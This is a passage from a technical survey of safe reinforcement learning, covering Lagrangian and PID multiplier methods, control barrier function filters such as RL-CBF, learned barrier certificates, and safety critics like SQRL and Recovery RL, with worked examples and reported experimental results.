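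In practice the algorithm alternates between two small updates:

θ ← θ + rate × (∇J − λ∇J_C),

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (measured cost − d)).

Here θ is the policy network's weights, and ∇J and ∇J_C are the directions of change in θ that increase reward and cost fastest.

Suppose the latest batch of episodes has an average cost of 60, the budget is 25 and the step size is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35. If λ was 0.50, it is now 0.85, so an unsafe step cancels 0.85 points of reward instead of 0.50. If the next batch has an average cost of 10, λ falls by 0.15 to 0.70. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for unsafe steps.

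Ray and colleagues added this scheme to PPO and its predecessor, TRPO. PPO is a widely used algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy's action probabilities. The study compared PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update and is designed to stay within the budget throughout training. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO.

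| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but gave up two thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept more reward but exceeded the cost limit in almost every environment, reversing an earlier comparison that had favoured it. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average reward was zero, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk. Ray and colleagues tuned every algorithm by hand and ran each three times per environment, so better settings might change the numbers. They also point to a limit that tuning is unlikely to remove, which is that standard algorithms of this kind keep no memory of past experience and so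 must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

### Why the multiplier lags and oscillates

The multiplier rises as long as cost is above the budget, even when cost is already falling fast, so it peaks just as cost returns to the budget. The penalty is then too large, and cost keeps falling below the budget. The multiplier declines until cost has climbed back to the budget. By then the penalty is at its lowest, and cost overshoots again.

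Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. Stooke and colleagues saw this quarter-cycle lag when they trained Doggo to press buttons, and found oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most Safety Gym environments.

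Calculating the best λ exactly at each round would make matters worse, because λ would jump between extremes. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so its minimum is at zero if cost is 24.9 and at the highest permitted value if cost is 25.1. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes this transition continuous.

Stooke and colleagues kept the running total and added two terms:

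λ = max(0, K_I·I + K_P·(cost − d) + K_D·max(0, cost − previous cost)).

I is the accumulated excess cost, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero, and each of the three constants sets the strength of one term. This is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the standard method in industrial controllers. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

A simplified model shows what the proportional term does. Suppose the correct value of λ is 1, and each round of training changes average cost by −20(λ − 1), so cost falls when λ is above 1 and rises when it is below. Training starts with λ at 1 and average cost at 45. We compare training with and without the proportional term, using an integral constant of 0.01 in both cases and a proportional constant of 0.02 in the first.

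| Round | λ, integral only | Cost | λ, with proportional term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 45 | 1.00 | 45 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 25 | 1.26 | 19 |
| 6 | 1.19 | 5 | 0.91 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 25 | 0.96 | 26 |
| 13 | 0.81 | 45 | 1.01 | 26 |

With only the integral term, cost returns to 45 after 13 rounds and the cycle repeats. The proportional term raises the multiplier immediately when cost is high and removes that increase as cost falls, so the swings die out. Real training is noisier and has some damping of its own.

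The derivative term responds before cost exceeds the limit. If cost rises from 15 to 20, still below the limit of 25, the term adds 5K_D to the multiplier. This slows the approach to the limit, much as a control barrier function slows the fall of h, but it acts between rounds of training rather than between actions.

In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues found that a larger integral constant also reduced the oscillations, but at high values the multiplier swung wildly and the agent received less reward. Adding the proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of integral constants while keeping reward high in all four environments they measured. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in their example. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them.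 The controller includes both the classic and the PID multiplier as special cases. Its tests are also all in simulation.

### Zero duality gap

Step 2 of the derivation reversed the order in which one chooses the policy and the price. In many optimisation problems this changes the answer, and mathematicians call the difference the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that in constrained reinforcement learning the difference is zero under these conditions:

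- Rewards and costs are bounded.
- At least one policy stays strictly below the budget (Slater's condition).
- The agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random.

The proof uses mixtures of policies. Suppose a fast policy earns 10 at a cost of 50, a careful one earns 4 at no cost, and the budget is 25. Using each in half of the episodes earns 7 at a cost of 25. Paternain and colleagues use the fact that a single randomised policy can always match the average reward and cost of such a mixture. As a result, the curve of best achievable reward against budget never bends upwards, so at every budget some straight line touches it from above. The slope of that line is the right price. Here it is 6/50 = 0.12, and at this price the Lagrangian's maximum is 10 − 0.12 × 25 = 7, which is also the best reward within the budget.

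The right multiplier λ is not enough to determine the right policy. At λ = 0.12, the fast policy, the careful policy and every mixture of the two have L = 7, although the fast policy's cost is twice the budget. The fast policy is best if λ is slightly lower, and the careful policy is best if λ is slightly higher. An agent that switches between them meets the budget only on average over its training.

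*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. This is mathematically true, but it assumes that the best policy can be found for each value of the multipliers. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that this maximisation is intractable for general policies. They show that neural networks lose little if they can approximate every policy closely, though errors can build up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the action probabilities can become an error of 0.1 in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

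In practice, algorithms alternate between improving the policy a little and updating the multiplier, rather than finding the best policy for each multiplier value. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs of convergence for this approach have relied on updating the multiplier much more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore go through many policies that exceed the cost limit before the penalty takes full effect.

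### How much the settings matter

Lagrangian methods are still the most common choice when the agent has no model of its environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). Researchers now often test them on Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023 as a successor to Safety Gym. It has similar navigation tasks and adds running robots that incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit. Another benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), also builds on Safety Gym.

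In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much results depend on the multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task they trained agents at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs at each value. The multiplier that just met the budget differed between tasks and changed with the budget, and results varied widely between runs with identical settings. Even a multiplier chosen from these measurements could leave the cost far from the budget. On a task where the Point robot moves in a circle, the value selected for a budget of 25 produced an average cost of about 5.

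Adjusting the multiplier automatically can work better than fixing it at a good value. On four navigation tasks with a budget of 25, Spoor and colleagues found that the ordinary update matched the best fixed multiplier on two and beat it on the other two. They attribute this to the different course training takes when the multiplier changes. Across all eight tasks, though, none of the fixed, ordinary and PID multipliers was consistently best, and the ranking on a single task could change with the budget. In the simplest goal-reaching task with a budget of 25, none of the three met the limit. These results support PID control less strongly than those of Stooke and colleagues, but Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting on these tasks, with the derivative term switched off.

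The multiplier λ's initial value and step size also need tuning. In *CSPO* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian became overly cautious when λ started high. When λ started low, the agent exceeded the cost limit for long periods or its cost oscillated. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the OmniSafe software library, includes a warning about the same trade-off.

λ has no universal scale because it converts units of cost into units of reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the right λ also rises tenfold. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, and training then went almost identically when they multiplied or divided rewards by ten. The scale also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the highest λ at which agents that adapt from recent experience without retraining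 kept at least 75% of their original reward. This was 1 in a small grid world, 10 for a car robot and 30 for the Point robot.

### What an average budget permits

Even perfect tuning controls only the average cost per episode. In Safety Gym, a policy with zero cost in 39 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the fortieth averages 1,000/40 = 25, the customary budget. Since an episode has 1,000 steps and each adds at most 1 to the cost, the robot is in unsafe contact throughout the fortieth episode. If this policy earns the same reward as one with a cost of 25 in every episode, the Lagrangian scores both the same whatever the multiplier, because it weights every unit of cost equally, regardless of the episode. The duality theorem relies on mixing policies, and such mixing can produce a policy like this one.

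Real training produces milder versions of the same thing. *Saute RL* (2022) reports per-episode costs for a simulated car learning to reach goals. With a PID multiplier, the average cost was 13.7, but 10% of episodes reached 48 or more and 1% reached 83 or more. The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the agent can account for the cost it has already incurred in the episode. This method's average cost was 0.2 and its 99th percentile was zero, with only slightly lower reward.

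Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, also keep a running total of cost within the episode. They criticise earlier penalties for responding only to costs already incurred. That is true of the multiplier, but many Lagrangian algorithms also train a cost critic, which brings predicted costs into the policy update. Zhang and Guo add the critic's prediction to the cost so far and multiply the reward by a weight that depends on the sum. With a budget of 25 and their example setting, the weight is close to 1 for most of the range, about 0.67 at a total of 24, zero at 25 and −2 at 26. The agent learns to avoid exceeding the budget in any single episode, but the method doesn't block actions that would exceed it.

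For some constraints, the designer wants to limit an average. Stooke and colleagues give wear on a robot's parts as an example. If a joint lasts for a certain number of hard impacts, it hardly matters whether they are spread out evenly or all happen in one week. The same holds for a monthly energy bill, and Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, mention average delay in a mobile network. They distinguish these cumulative constraints from instantaneous ones, such as a limit on how far a robot arm may twist, which must hold for every action. Avoiding collisions with people is clearly an instantaneous constraint. Safety Gym's cost signal does not distinguish between the two kinds, since each step inside a painted danger zone adds 1, and so does each step spent pushing against a pillar.

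### A logarithmic barrier on average cost

Liu and colleagues replace the multiplier with the logarithmic barrier from classical optimisation. Their method, interior-point policy optimisation, maximises

PPO's reward objective + (1/t)·log(d − J_C(π)),

where t is a positive constant. With d = 25, the logarithm is 2.3 for a policy with an average cost of 15, zero at 24 and −2.3 at 24.9. Differentiating this term shows that it acts like a multiplier of

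λ = 1 / (t·(d − J_C)).

For t = 20, this penalty weight is 0.005 at a cost of 15, 0.05 at 24 and 0.5 at 24.9. It depends only on the current margin, so it doesn't lag as a running total would.

The barrier keeps the policy slightly further from the limit than necessary. Liu and colleagues prove that with m constraints this lowers the best value of the objective by at most m/t, which is 0.05 for one constraint and t = 20. A larger t reduces the loss but slows training. In their experiments, with ten runs per task, the method earned more reward than CPO at lower cost. It also did better overall than a Lagrangian method, which matched its final policy on one task but varied more during training. On another task, the Lagrangian method did badly with a starting multiplier and learning rate that Liu and colleagues call poor, so part of the barrier method's advantage is that it needs less tuning.

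The theorem assumes that the best policy lies strictly within the budget, and training must start there too. For a policy with an average cost of 60, the formula requires the logarithm of −35, which is undefined. Stooke and colleagues object that a randomly initialised agent may start over budget, and that noisy cost estimates can push it over later in training.

The logarithmic barrier is easy to confuse with a control barrier function because of its name, and both become stricter near a limit. But a filter uses h to test each action, whereas the logarithmic barrier depends on a policy's average cost and affects only how training changes the network's weights. If the costly episode in the earlier example came once in 50 instead of once in 40, the average would be 20 and the barrier term would be (log 5)/t, the same as for a policy that costs 20 every time. After training, the barrier is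 no longer used, and the robot carries out whatever action the policy chooses.

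## RL-CBF: filtering an agent while it learns

The Lagrangian method needs unsafe experience to learn from, and the cruise controller needs reliable equations of motion. Many robots fall between these two cases because engineers can write equations for them, but the equations leave out friction, flexible joints or the slope of the floor. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) designed a filter for such robots in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. A standard learning algorithm proposes actions, a control barrier function corrects them, and data from the robot's movements gradually improve the model used to make the corrections.

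Cheng and colleagues call the method RL-CBF and present it as the first to combine control barrier functions with model-free reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from experience without planning through a model. Much of the later research on filtered learning agents builds on it.

### A rough model and a learned remainder

The method splits the equations of motion into three parts:

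s_next = f(s) + g(s)·a + d(s).

Here f predicts the next state if the robot takes no action, and g gives the effect of the action a. Engineers supply both. The remainder d is whatever their model misses. After each step, the robot can measure it by subtracting the predicted state from the observed one:

measured d = s_next − f(s) − g(s)·a.

The filter also needs d at states the robot has not visited, so it estimates d with a Gaussian process. This method fits an unknown function to data and gives, for every input, a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for the error of that estimate. A formula called the kernel scores how similar two states are, which determines how much a measurement at one affects μ and σ at the other.

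Suppose the estimate is 0 everywhere at first, with a standard deviation of 1, and the robot then measures d = 0.5 without noise. At a state with a similarity of 0.9 to the measured one, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. At a state with a similarity of 0, the estimate and standard deviation don't change. The uncertainty therefore shrinks near states the robot has visited and stays large elsewhere. The time needed to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Cheng and colleagues use only the latest thousand or so.

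### Subtracting the uncertainty from the margin

The discrete barrier condition requires h(next) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now). Because the next state is uncertain, the filter requires this inequality to hold for every plausible value of d.

1. The Gaussian process places each component of d between μ − kσ and μ + kσ. With k = 2, the interval contains the true value with a probability of about 95%.
2. Cheng and colleagues use linear barriers, h(s) = p·s + q, where p is a list of fixed weights and q a constant. Inserting the model gives h(next) = p·(f(s) + g(s)·a + d(s)) + q.
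3. In the worst case, each component of d lies at whichever end of its interval lowers h. Then p·d = p·μ − k|p|·σ, where |p| contains the absolute values of the weights.
4. The action must therefore satisfy

p·(f(s) + g(s)·a + μ) + q − k|p|·σ ≥ (1 − η)·h(s).

The filter knows everything here except a, which enters linearly, so a quadratic program can find the smallest correction.

If two cars must stay 2 metres apart and are now 3 metres apart, h = 1. With η = 0.1, the next score must be at least 0.9. Suppose the model predicts 0.95 for some action. If |p|·σ is 0.04, the filter subtracts twice that, which leaves 0.87, and rejects the action. If further data reduce |p|·σ to 0.02, the result is 0.91 and the same action passes. The filter therefore allows more actions near the edge of the safe set as the model improves, and fewer in unfamiliar states.

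### Slack and the enlarged safe set

Sometimes no action within the motor's limits passes this test. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the right-hand side fall by a slack ε, and penalize slack so heavily in the quadratic program (with a weight of 10¹², for example) that the filter uses it only when necessary. This slack relaxes the safety rule itself, whereas the slack in the cruise controller relaxed the speed goal and kept the distance rule hard.

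The consequences are bounded if the slack is. Suppose it never exceeds ε, so that

h(next) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now) − ε.

Adding ε/η to both sides, and using the fact that ε/η − ε = (1 − η)·ε/η, gives

h(next) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)·(h(now) + ε/η).

This is the ordinary barrier condition for the shifted score h + ε/η, which therefore never becomes negative. The system may leave the original safe set, but it stays in the larger set where h ≥ −ε/η.

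With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.1, the larger set is h ≥ −0.2. If a system starts at h = 0 and uses the full slack at every step, h falls to −0.02, −0.038 and −0.054 in the first three steps, reaches about −0.13 after ten, and never falls below −0.2. For the two cars, this means a gap of at least 1.8 metres instead of 2. With η = 0.05, the same slack would allow h to fall to −0.4. A small α had the same drawback for the car on the hilly road.

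The lemma requires the slack to stay within ε throughout the enlarged set, which is difficult to verify. A car that no longer has enough distance to brake may need more slack at every step, and then the bound does not apply.

### Learning from the corrected action

At each step, the policy proposes an action and the robot carries out the filtered version. In the cruise-control example, the policy proposed accelerating at 1 m/s² when the limit was −1.1, so the filter added −2.1 and the car braked. The simplest design updates the policy around its own proposal. TRPO changes a policy only slightly in each round, so the next proposal is again close to +1 and the filter has to add about −2.1 again. The algorithm therefore uses experience from braking to search among accelerations that the filter will never let through.

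Cheng and colleagues instead make past corrections part of the policy. In round k of training, the robot carries out

policy output + all corrections from earlier rounds + new correction.

In the example, the −2.1 correction is now part of the proposed action. If the policy network still outputs +1, the total is −1.1, which passes the filter, so the new correction is zero. The next update then searches around the braking that the car actually performed.

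Computing the earlier corrections exactly would mean storing every past policy and solving a quadratic program for each one at every step, so a second neural network learns to approximate their sum. Its errors don't weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter checks the complete proposal afterwards. They do undermine another theorem in the paper, which limits how much expected reward can fall from one round to the next under TRPO. That theorem also applies to the proposal before the newest correction, not to the action the agent takes. Cheng and colleagues argue that the two soon match, because the proposals become safe and the filter stops intervening.

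### A pendulum and a chain of five cars

In the first experiment, a motor has to balance a simulated pendulum upright while keeping it within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical. The pendulum's mass and length are both 1, but the filter's model assumes 1.4 for each. Cheng and colleagues trained agents with and without the filter, using TRPO and DDPG, an algorithm that learns a Q-function from stored experience.

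Neither filtered agent left the permitted range during training, while both unfiltered agents went far outside it. The filtered agents quickly came close to the best possible reward. The unfiltered ones sometimes found equally good policies, but more slowly and less reliably. In the first round, the filter made the smallest correction that would keep the pendulum within the range, which held it near the edge. By the last round, the pendulum quickly swung upright without any corrections.

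The two 40% errors compound because the effect of torque is proportional to 1/(mass × length²). The real pendulum therefore responds 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 times as strongly as the model predicts. This error depends on the action, whereas the theory assumes that d depends only on the state. The Gaussian process cannot represent the error exactly, so the pendulum stayed safe under conditions the theorem doesn't cover.

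In the second experiment, five cars drive in a line through congested traffic and the agent controls the fourth. It earns reward for saving fuel and a penalty when a gap is 3 metres or less. The filter enforces a minimum gap of 2 metres to the cars in front and behind. The filter's model omits drag and is slightly inaccurate about how the neighbouring drivers react, and every car's acceleration contains random noise.

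The filtered agents never broke the 2-metre rule. Without the filter, almost all trials included collisions, even late in training and despite the penalty. TRPO learned faster and reached a higher reward with the filter, although it occasionally did as well without the filter. DDPG failed to learn a good driving policy either way, but the filtered version still kept the required distance.

Cheng and colleagues compared the filter with agents that had no safety mechanism beyond the reward. They did not test it against a Lagrangian method or CPO, so their results do not show how it would fare against constrained training. The filter also starts with a barrier function and an approximate model, which the unfiltered agents lack.

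An informal student project casts doubt on the explanation for the faster learning. In *A Brief Look into How Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods Compare to "Unsafe" Methods*, Hamilton (2020) modified the published DDPG code for a pendulum with a limit of 15 degrees and a much weaker motor. Unfiltered DDPG learned about as fast as the filtered version when it began every episode near upright. One of the three filtered agents left the permitted range in all 100 of its test runs, and two of the three did so once Hamilton removed the filter. All the agents trained without a filter passed the same tests, but those tests did not measure violations during training. Three training runs on altered code are too few to overturn the original result, but they show that it depends on the task.

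### What the guarantee assumes

The pendulum's motor partly explains the difference. In the original experiment, the acceleration from gravity at 1 radian is a little over a quarter of the motor's maximum. In Hamilton's version, it is almost two thirds at 15 degrees, so the filter has less spare force. The simulated cars have even more to spare than the original pendulum, because the paper allows them accelerations of up to 100 in either direction, about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds. With ordinary brakes, the barrier would have to include a braking distance, as in the cruise controller.

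Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a valid h and that computing one is difficult. A plausible formula for h may not be enough to prevent violations. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents trained with hand-made barriers as constraints had no violations in lane keeping, some in cruise control, more with a pendulum and the most with a quadrotor.

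The uncertainty estimate must also be right. The 95% confidence level applies to a single state, so covering every state the robot visits requires wider intervals or further assumptions about d. With wider intervals, the filter subtracts more from the margin and may reject every action where data are scarce.

*Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, 2022) addresses this problem by checking whether the existing data still guarantee at least one safe direction of action, and collecting new measurements when they do not. Castañeda tests the method in simulations of adaptive cruise control. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), Capone, Cosner and colleagues present a method that, when no action passes the safety check, chooses exploratory actions whose results will help to restore safety. They prove that it keeps the system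 safe without a backup controller, even if the learned model starts with an estimate of zero everywhere.

### Curved barriers and training through the filter

Linear barriers can describe only regions with flat sides. Suppose a robot chooses its velocity a and must avoid a round obstacle, and h is its squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius. In the discrete condition, h(next) contains the square of a, but a quadratic program allows only linear constraints. The continuous condition avoids this problem because it uses dh/dt, which is linear in a whatever the shape of h.

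Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore return to the continuous form. A robust control barrier function must satisfy its condition for every disturbance in a given set, and they learn this set with Gaussian processes. For the intervals they use, the condition works out as

∇h·(f + g·a + μ) − k|∇h|·σ ≥ −α(h),

where f, g and μ now describe rates of change. The term ∇h, the slope of h in each state variable, takes the place of the fixed weights p. The guarantee carries over to a digital controller only if it solves the program often enough. Emam and colleagues also keep a slack variable for states in which no action passes.

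They also object to how RL-CBF learns from its corrections, because the network that imitates past corrections is only approximate and the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, without modeling how it works. Their version calculates how the filtered action changes when the policy's proposed action changes, and uses this to train the policy. The critic scores the action the robot carried out.

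In ten training runs on Emam and colleagues' version of the five-car task, this agent needed far fewer episodes than agents with an ordinary filter, with or without the imitation network. Several runs with the ordinary filter and no imitation network never produced a useful policy. On a wheeled robot avoiding round obstacles, training through the filter helped only slightly. Emam and colleagues attribute the larger benefit in the car task to the abrupt braking and acceleration that the filter causes in traffic, which are hard to learn as part of the environment. No safety violations occurred in any of these experiments.

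They also found that a filter can affect what the agent learns. The agent learns low values for routes near the training obstacles because the filter kept diverting the robot there, and these values are wrong once the obstacles move. In a "modular" version, the filter still corrects every action, but the agent estimates values as if the filter will not intervene later. The table gives the share of 200 new obstacle layouts in which each agent reached its goal.

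| Training | Wheeled robot | Simulated quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles and no filter | 81% | 87% |
| Ordinary filter | 21% | 34% |
| Training through the filter | 17% | 52% |
| Modular version | 63% | 69% |

Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, also allow curved safe sets. They add a corrective action to any learned policy, and this correction grows steeply towards the edge of the safe set. Their method needs less of the model, because computing the correction requires g but not f. Some earlier methods put the barrier into the cost that the agent learns to minimise, so their guarantees held only if learning succeeded. Cohen and Belta prove safety whether or not learning succeeds, but their proof sets no limit on the size of the action, and they warn that the correction may exceed what real motors can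 deliver.

### Learning the barrier itself

All these filters need someone to supply h. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) gives the difficulty of supplying it as a main reason for learning barriers from data. *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani, 2020) computes h and a lower bound on the probability of staying safe from a learned model, and demonstrates the method on a jet engine model. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a barrier from recorded transitions, with an added term for uncertainty, and uses it to correct a learning agent's actions.

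In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) give their agent even less to start with, only a description of the unsafe states and one safe policy that earns hardly any reward. It has no equations of motion and no earlier data. They learn a barrier certificate for the current policy. This certificate is looser than the original kind because h may fall as long as it never becomes negative.

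The formula for h ensures that it is positive at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state:

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + e^(F(s) − F(s₀))) − B(s).

F is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and B is a hand-written function that is close to zero at typical safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At s₀, h is about 0.31 (1 − log 2), whatever the network has learned. At any unsafe state, h is negative because the logarithm is positive and B exceeds 1.

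Training has to ensure that the policy never leaves the set where h ≥ 0. The program searches for states inside the set from which the policy might leave it, and adjusts F to eliminate these counterexamples. Several neural networks predict the next state, and h must be at least zero at every predicted state. This is harder to achieve where the networks disagree, so the certified set tends to be smaller.

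To explore, the agent samples small variations on the certified policy's action and takes one that passes the check. If none passes, it falls back on the policy's own action. The new data improve the predictions, which allows a larger certified set, and the policy then trains for more reward within that set.

Luo and Ma tested this on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks, three of which reward the agent for getting close to danger. In one, the agent must hold the pendulum at 0.41 radians, the largest angle at which the motor can still balance it, so a small overshoot can make recovery impossible. The method had no violations in four training runs per task. CPO, two methods that learn to predict failure, and an unconstrained algorithm all had many, up to several hundred on some tasks. The failure-prediction methods had also received 40,000 steps of recorded experience, some of it unsafe. The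 unconstrained algorithm earned the most reward on both cart-pole tasks.

When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a handwritten one, the agent earned little reward and violated the limits many times. They suspect that the fallback policy sometimes had no action that would keep the agent inside the set defined by that certificate.

The method has no formal guarantee, and Luo and Ma do not claim one. The search can miss a counterexample, and all the prediction networks can be wrong in the same way. Each state in their tasks has only two to four numbers. When states had more numbers, they found it harder to learn an accurate enough dynamics model, even for states like those in the training data.

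## Safety critics: excluding actions by predicted failure

Luo and Ma's agent learned its own barrier, but it still needed networks that predict the next state. When a robot hand turns a cube, it is hard to specify which finger movements will lead to a drop, but easy to tell when the cube has fallen. A safety critic is a cost critic that predicts the chance of failure, and it learns only from whether failures occurred. A filter then excludes actions whose predicted chance of failure is too high.

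### SQRL: a critic that predicts failure

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. The agent first practises an easy task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. It then moves to a harder task with the filter on. In both phases, a failure ends the episode.

The critic's score is 1 at a failure. At any other state it is

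Q(s, a) = γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. With γ = 0.7, an action that is certain to cause a failure at the next step scores 0.7. If the failure comes after two steps, the score is 0.49, and after three it is 0.34. If it happens only half the time, the score is half as large. Srinivasan and colleagues call this quantity the discounted probability of failure.

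The score also depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. Suppose a walking robot takes a careful step, then lurches forward and falls. If the training data contain many such lurches, the careful step gets a high score too. SQRL therefore trains the critic on episodes in which the filter is already active. However, the code draws a′ from the unfiltered policy when it computes the right-hand side of the equation, because the critic was too pessimistic early in training and rejected most safe actions.

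The filter masks every action whose score exceeds a threshold ε:

π_filtered(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Since a robot's actions are continuous, the program samples several from the policy, discards those that score above the threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none pass, it takes the one with the lowest score. In the practice phase, it prefers actions just below the threshold because their outcomes help most in locating the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. In the second phase, SQRL also subtracts the critic's score, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from the reward, so it combines a filter with the Lagrangian method.

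All three of the paper's test environments are simulated. In the first, an agent with noisy movements can reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route. In the second, a four-legged robot called Minitaur practises walking at 0.3 m/s and must then reach 0.4 m/s. In the third, a five-fingered hand practises turning a cube by 90 degrees and must then turn it by 135 degrees.

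During the second phase, the SQRL agent fell into the lava about 1% of the time. Minitaur fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and roughly three times as often with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, without a safety critic. SQRL also dropped the cube less often than the other methods tested, including CPO, but plain SAC turned the cube more successfully. In the lava task, raising the threshold made the agent take more risk. With ε = 0.05 it took the long way round, and with ε = 0.2 it went between the pits.

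### What the SQRL theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy used in the second phase keeps its discounted probability of failure below ε. They make four assumptions, which they say apply to the analysis and not to the experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- The practice data cover every state and action that occurs in the new task.
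- An action that can cause an immediate failure does so with a probability above ε.
- From every state that is not itself a failure, some action can lead to another such state.

The last assumption excludes many of the situations a filter is meant to handle. When the cart from the first section is too close to the end of the track to stop, it eventually reaches a state from which every action takes it off the track. Without randomness, the assumption rules out such states, so the cart could always avoid leaving the track. The third assumption is also slightly too weak for the proof. With γ = 0.7, an action with a 12% chance of immediate failure and no later risk scores 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the filter allows it.

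The experiments also include conditions where the assumption that the critic is exact may not hold. In one variant of the Minitaur task, the friction under the feet rises by 25% after practice, so the critic's predictions are based on how the robot moved before the change.

### Recovery RL: handing control to a second policy

When no sampled action passes, SQRL can only take the least bad one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a second policy for this case. The task policy is trained to maximize reward without considering safety. If the critic scores its proposed action above the threshold, a recovery policy, trained only to lower the critic's score, chooses the action for that step instead. The recovery policy is either an ordinary policy network or a planner that uses a learned model of the robot.

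The critic uses the same equation as SQRL's critic, and its training starts from recorded data that include failures. For a task where a robot arm must pull a red block out from among others without toppling any, the data contain 20,000 steps, 363 of which are violations. People can collect such data under supervision, for example by deliberately steering a robot into obstacles.

As in RL-CBF, the executed action can differ from the proposed one, which complicates learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues solve this by storing each outcome under the proposed action. If the task policy proposes "right" and the recovery policy moves the agent left, the program stores the outcome under "right", so the task policy can learn that proposing "right" in this situation moves the agent left. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task.

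The paper compares Recovery RL with five other methods, including SQRL and Lagrangian relaxation, on six simulated tasks. The comparison with Lagrangian relaxation has unusually few confounds because both methods use SAC and the same critic, trained on the same recorded failures. Lagrangian relaxation uses the critic's score only as a weighted penalty in training, while Recovery RL uses it to test each action.

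The earlier methods typically completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL, with many more violations. On the block task, Recovery RL with planning had the most successes and the fewest violations, and it was less sensitive to its settings than Lagrangian relaxation was to the multiplier. With an additional moving obstacle, it completed fewer tasks than the best alternative. Thananjeyan and colleagues also ran three trials per method on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to steer around obstacles using camera images. Recovery RL again did better than Lagrangian relaxation.

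The reported advantage is a factor of 2 to 20 in simulation and 3 on the real robot. These factors compare ratios of successes to violations, with one added to each count. An agent with 100 successes and one violation scores 101/2 = 50.5, while an agent with 100 successes and nine violations scores 101/10 = 10.1. Eight more violations reduce the score fivefold, so the large factors partly reflect how few violations there were.

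The paper also records whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. On the block task, it was in control for at least 95% of violations. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation, either because it was not good enough or because it took over too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation happened, so the critic had scored the action that caused the violation as acceptable every time.

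### When a threshold on predicted cost is a barrier

Late warnings are partly a result of the discount factor. To see why, let V(s) be the critic's score for a state when the agent follows the safest policy from there. For a system without randomness, the Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = c + γV(s′),

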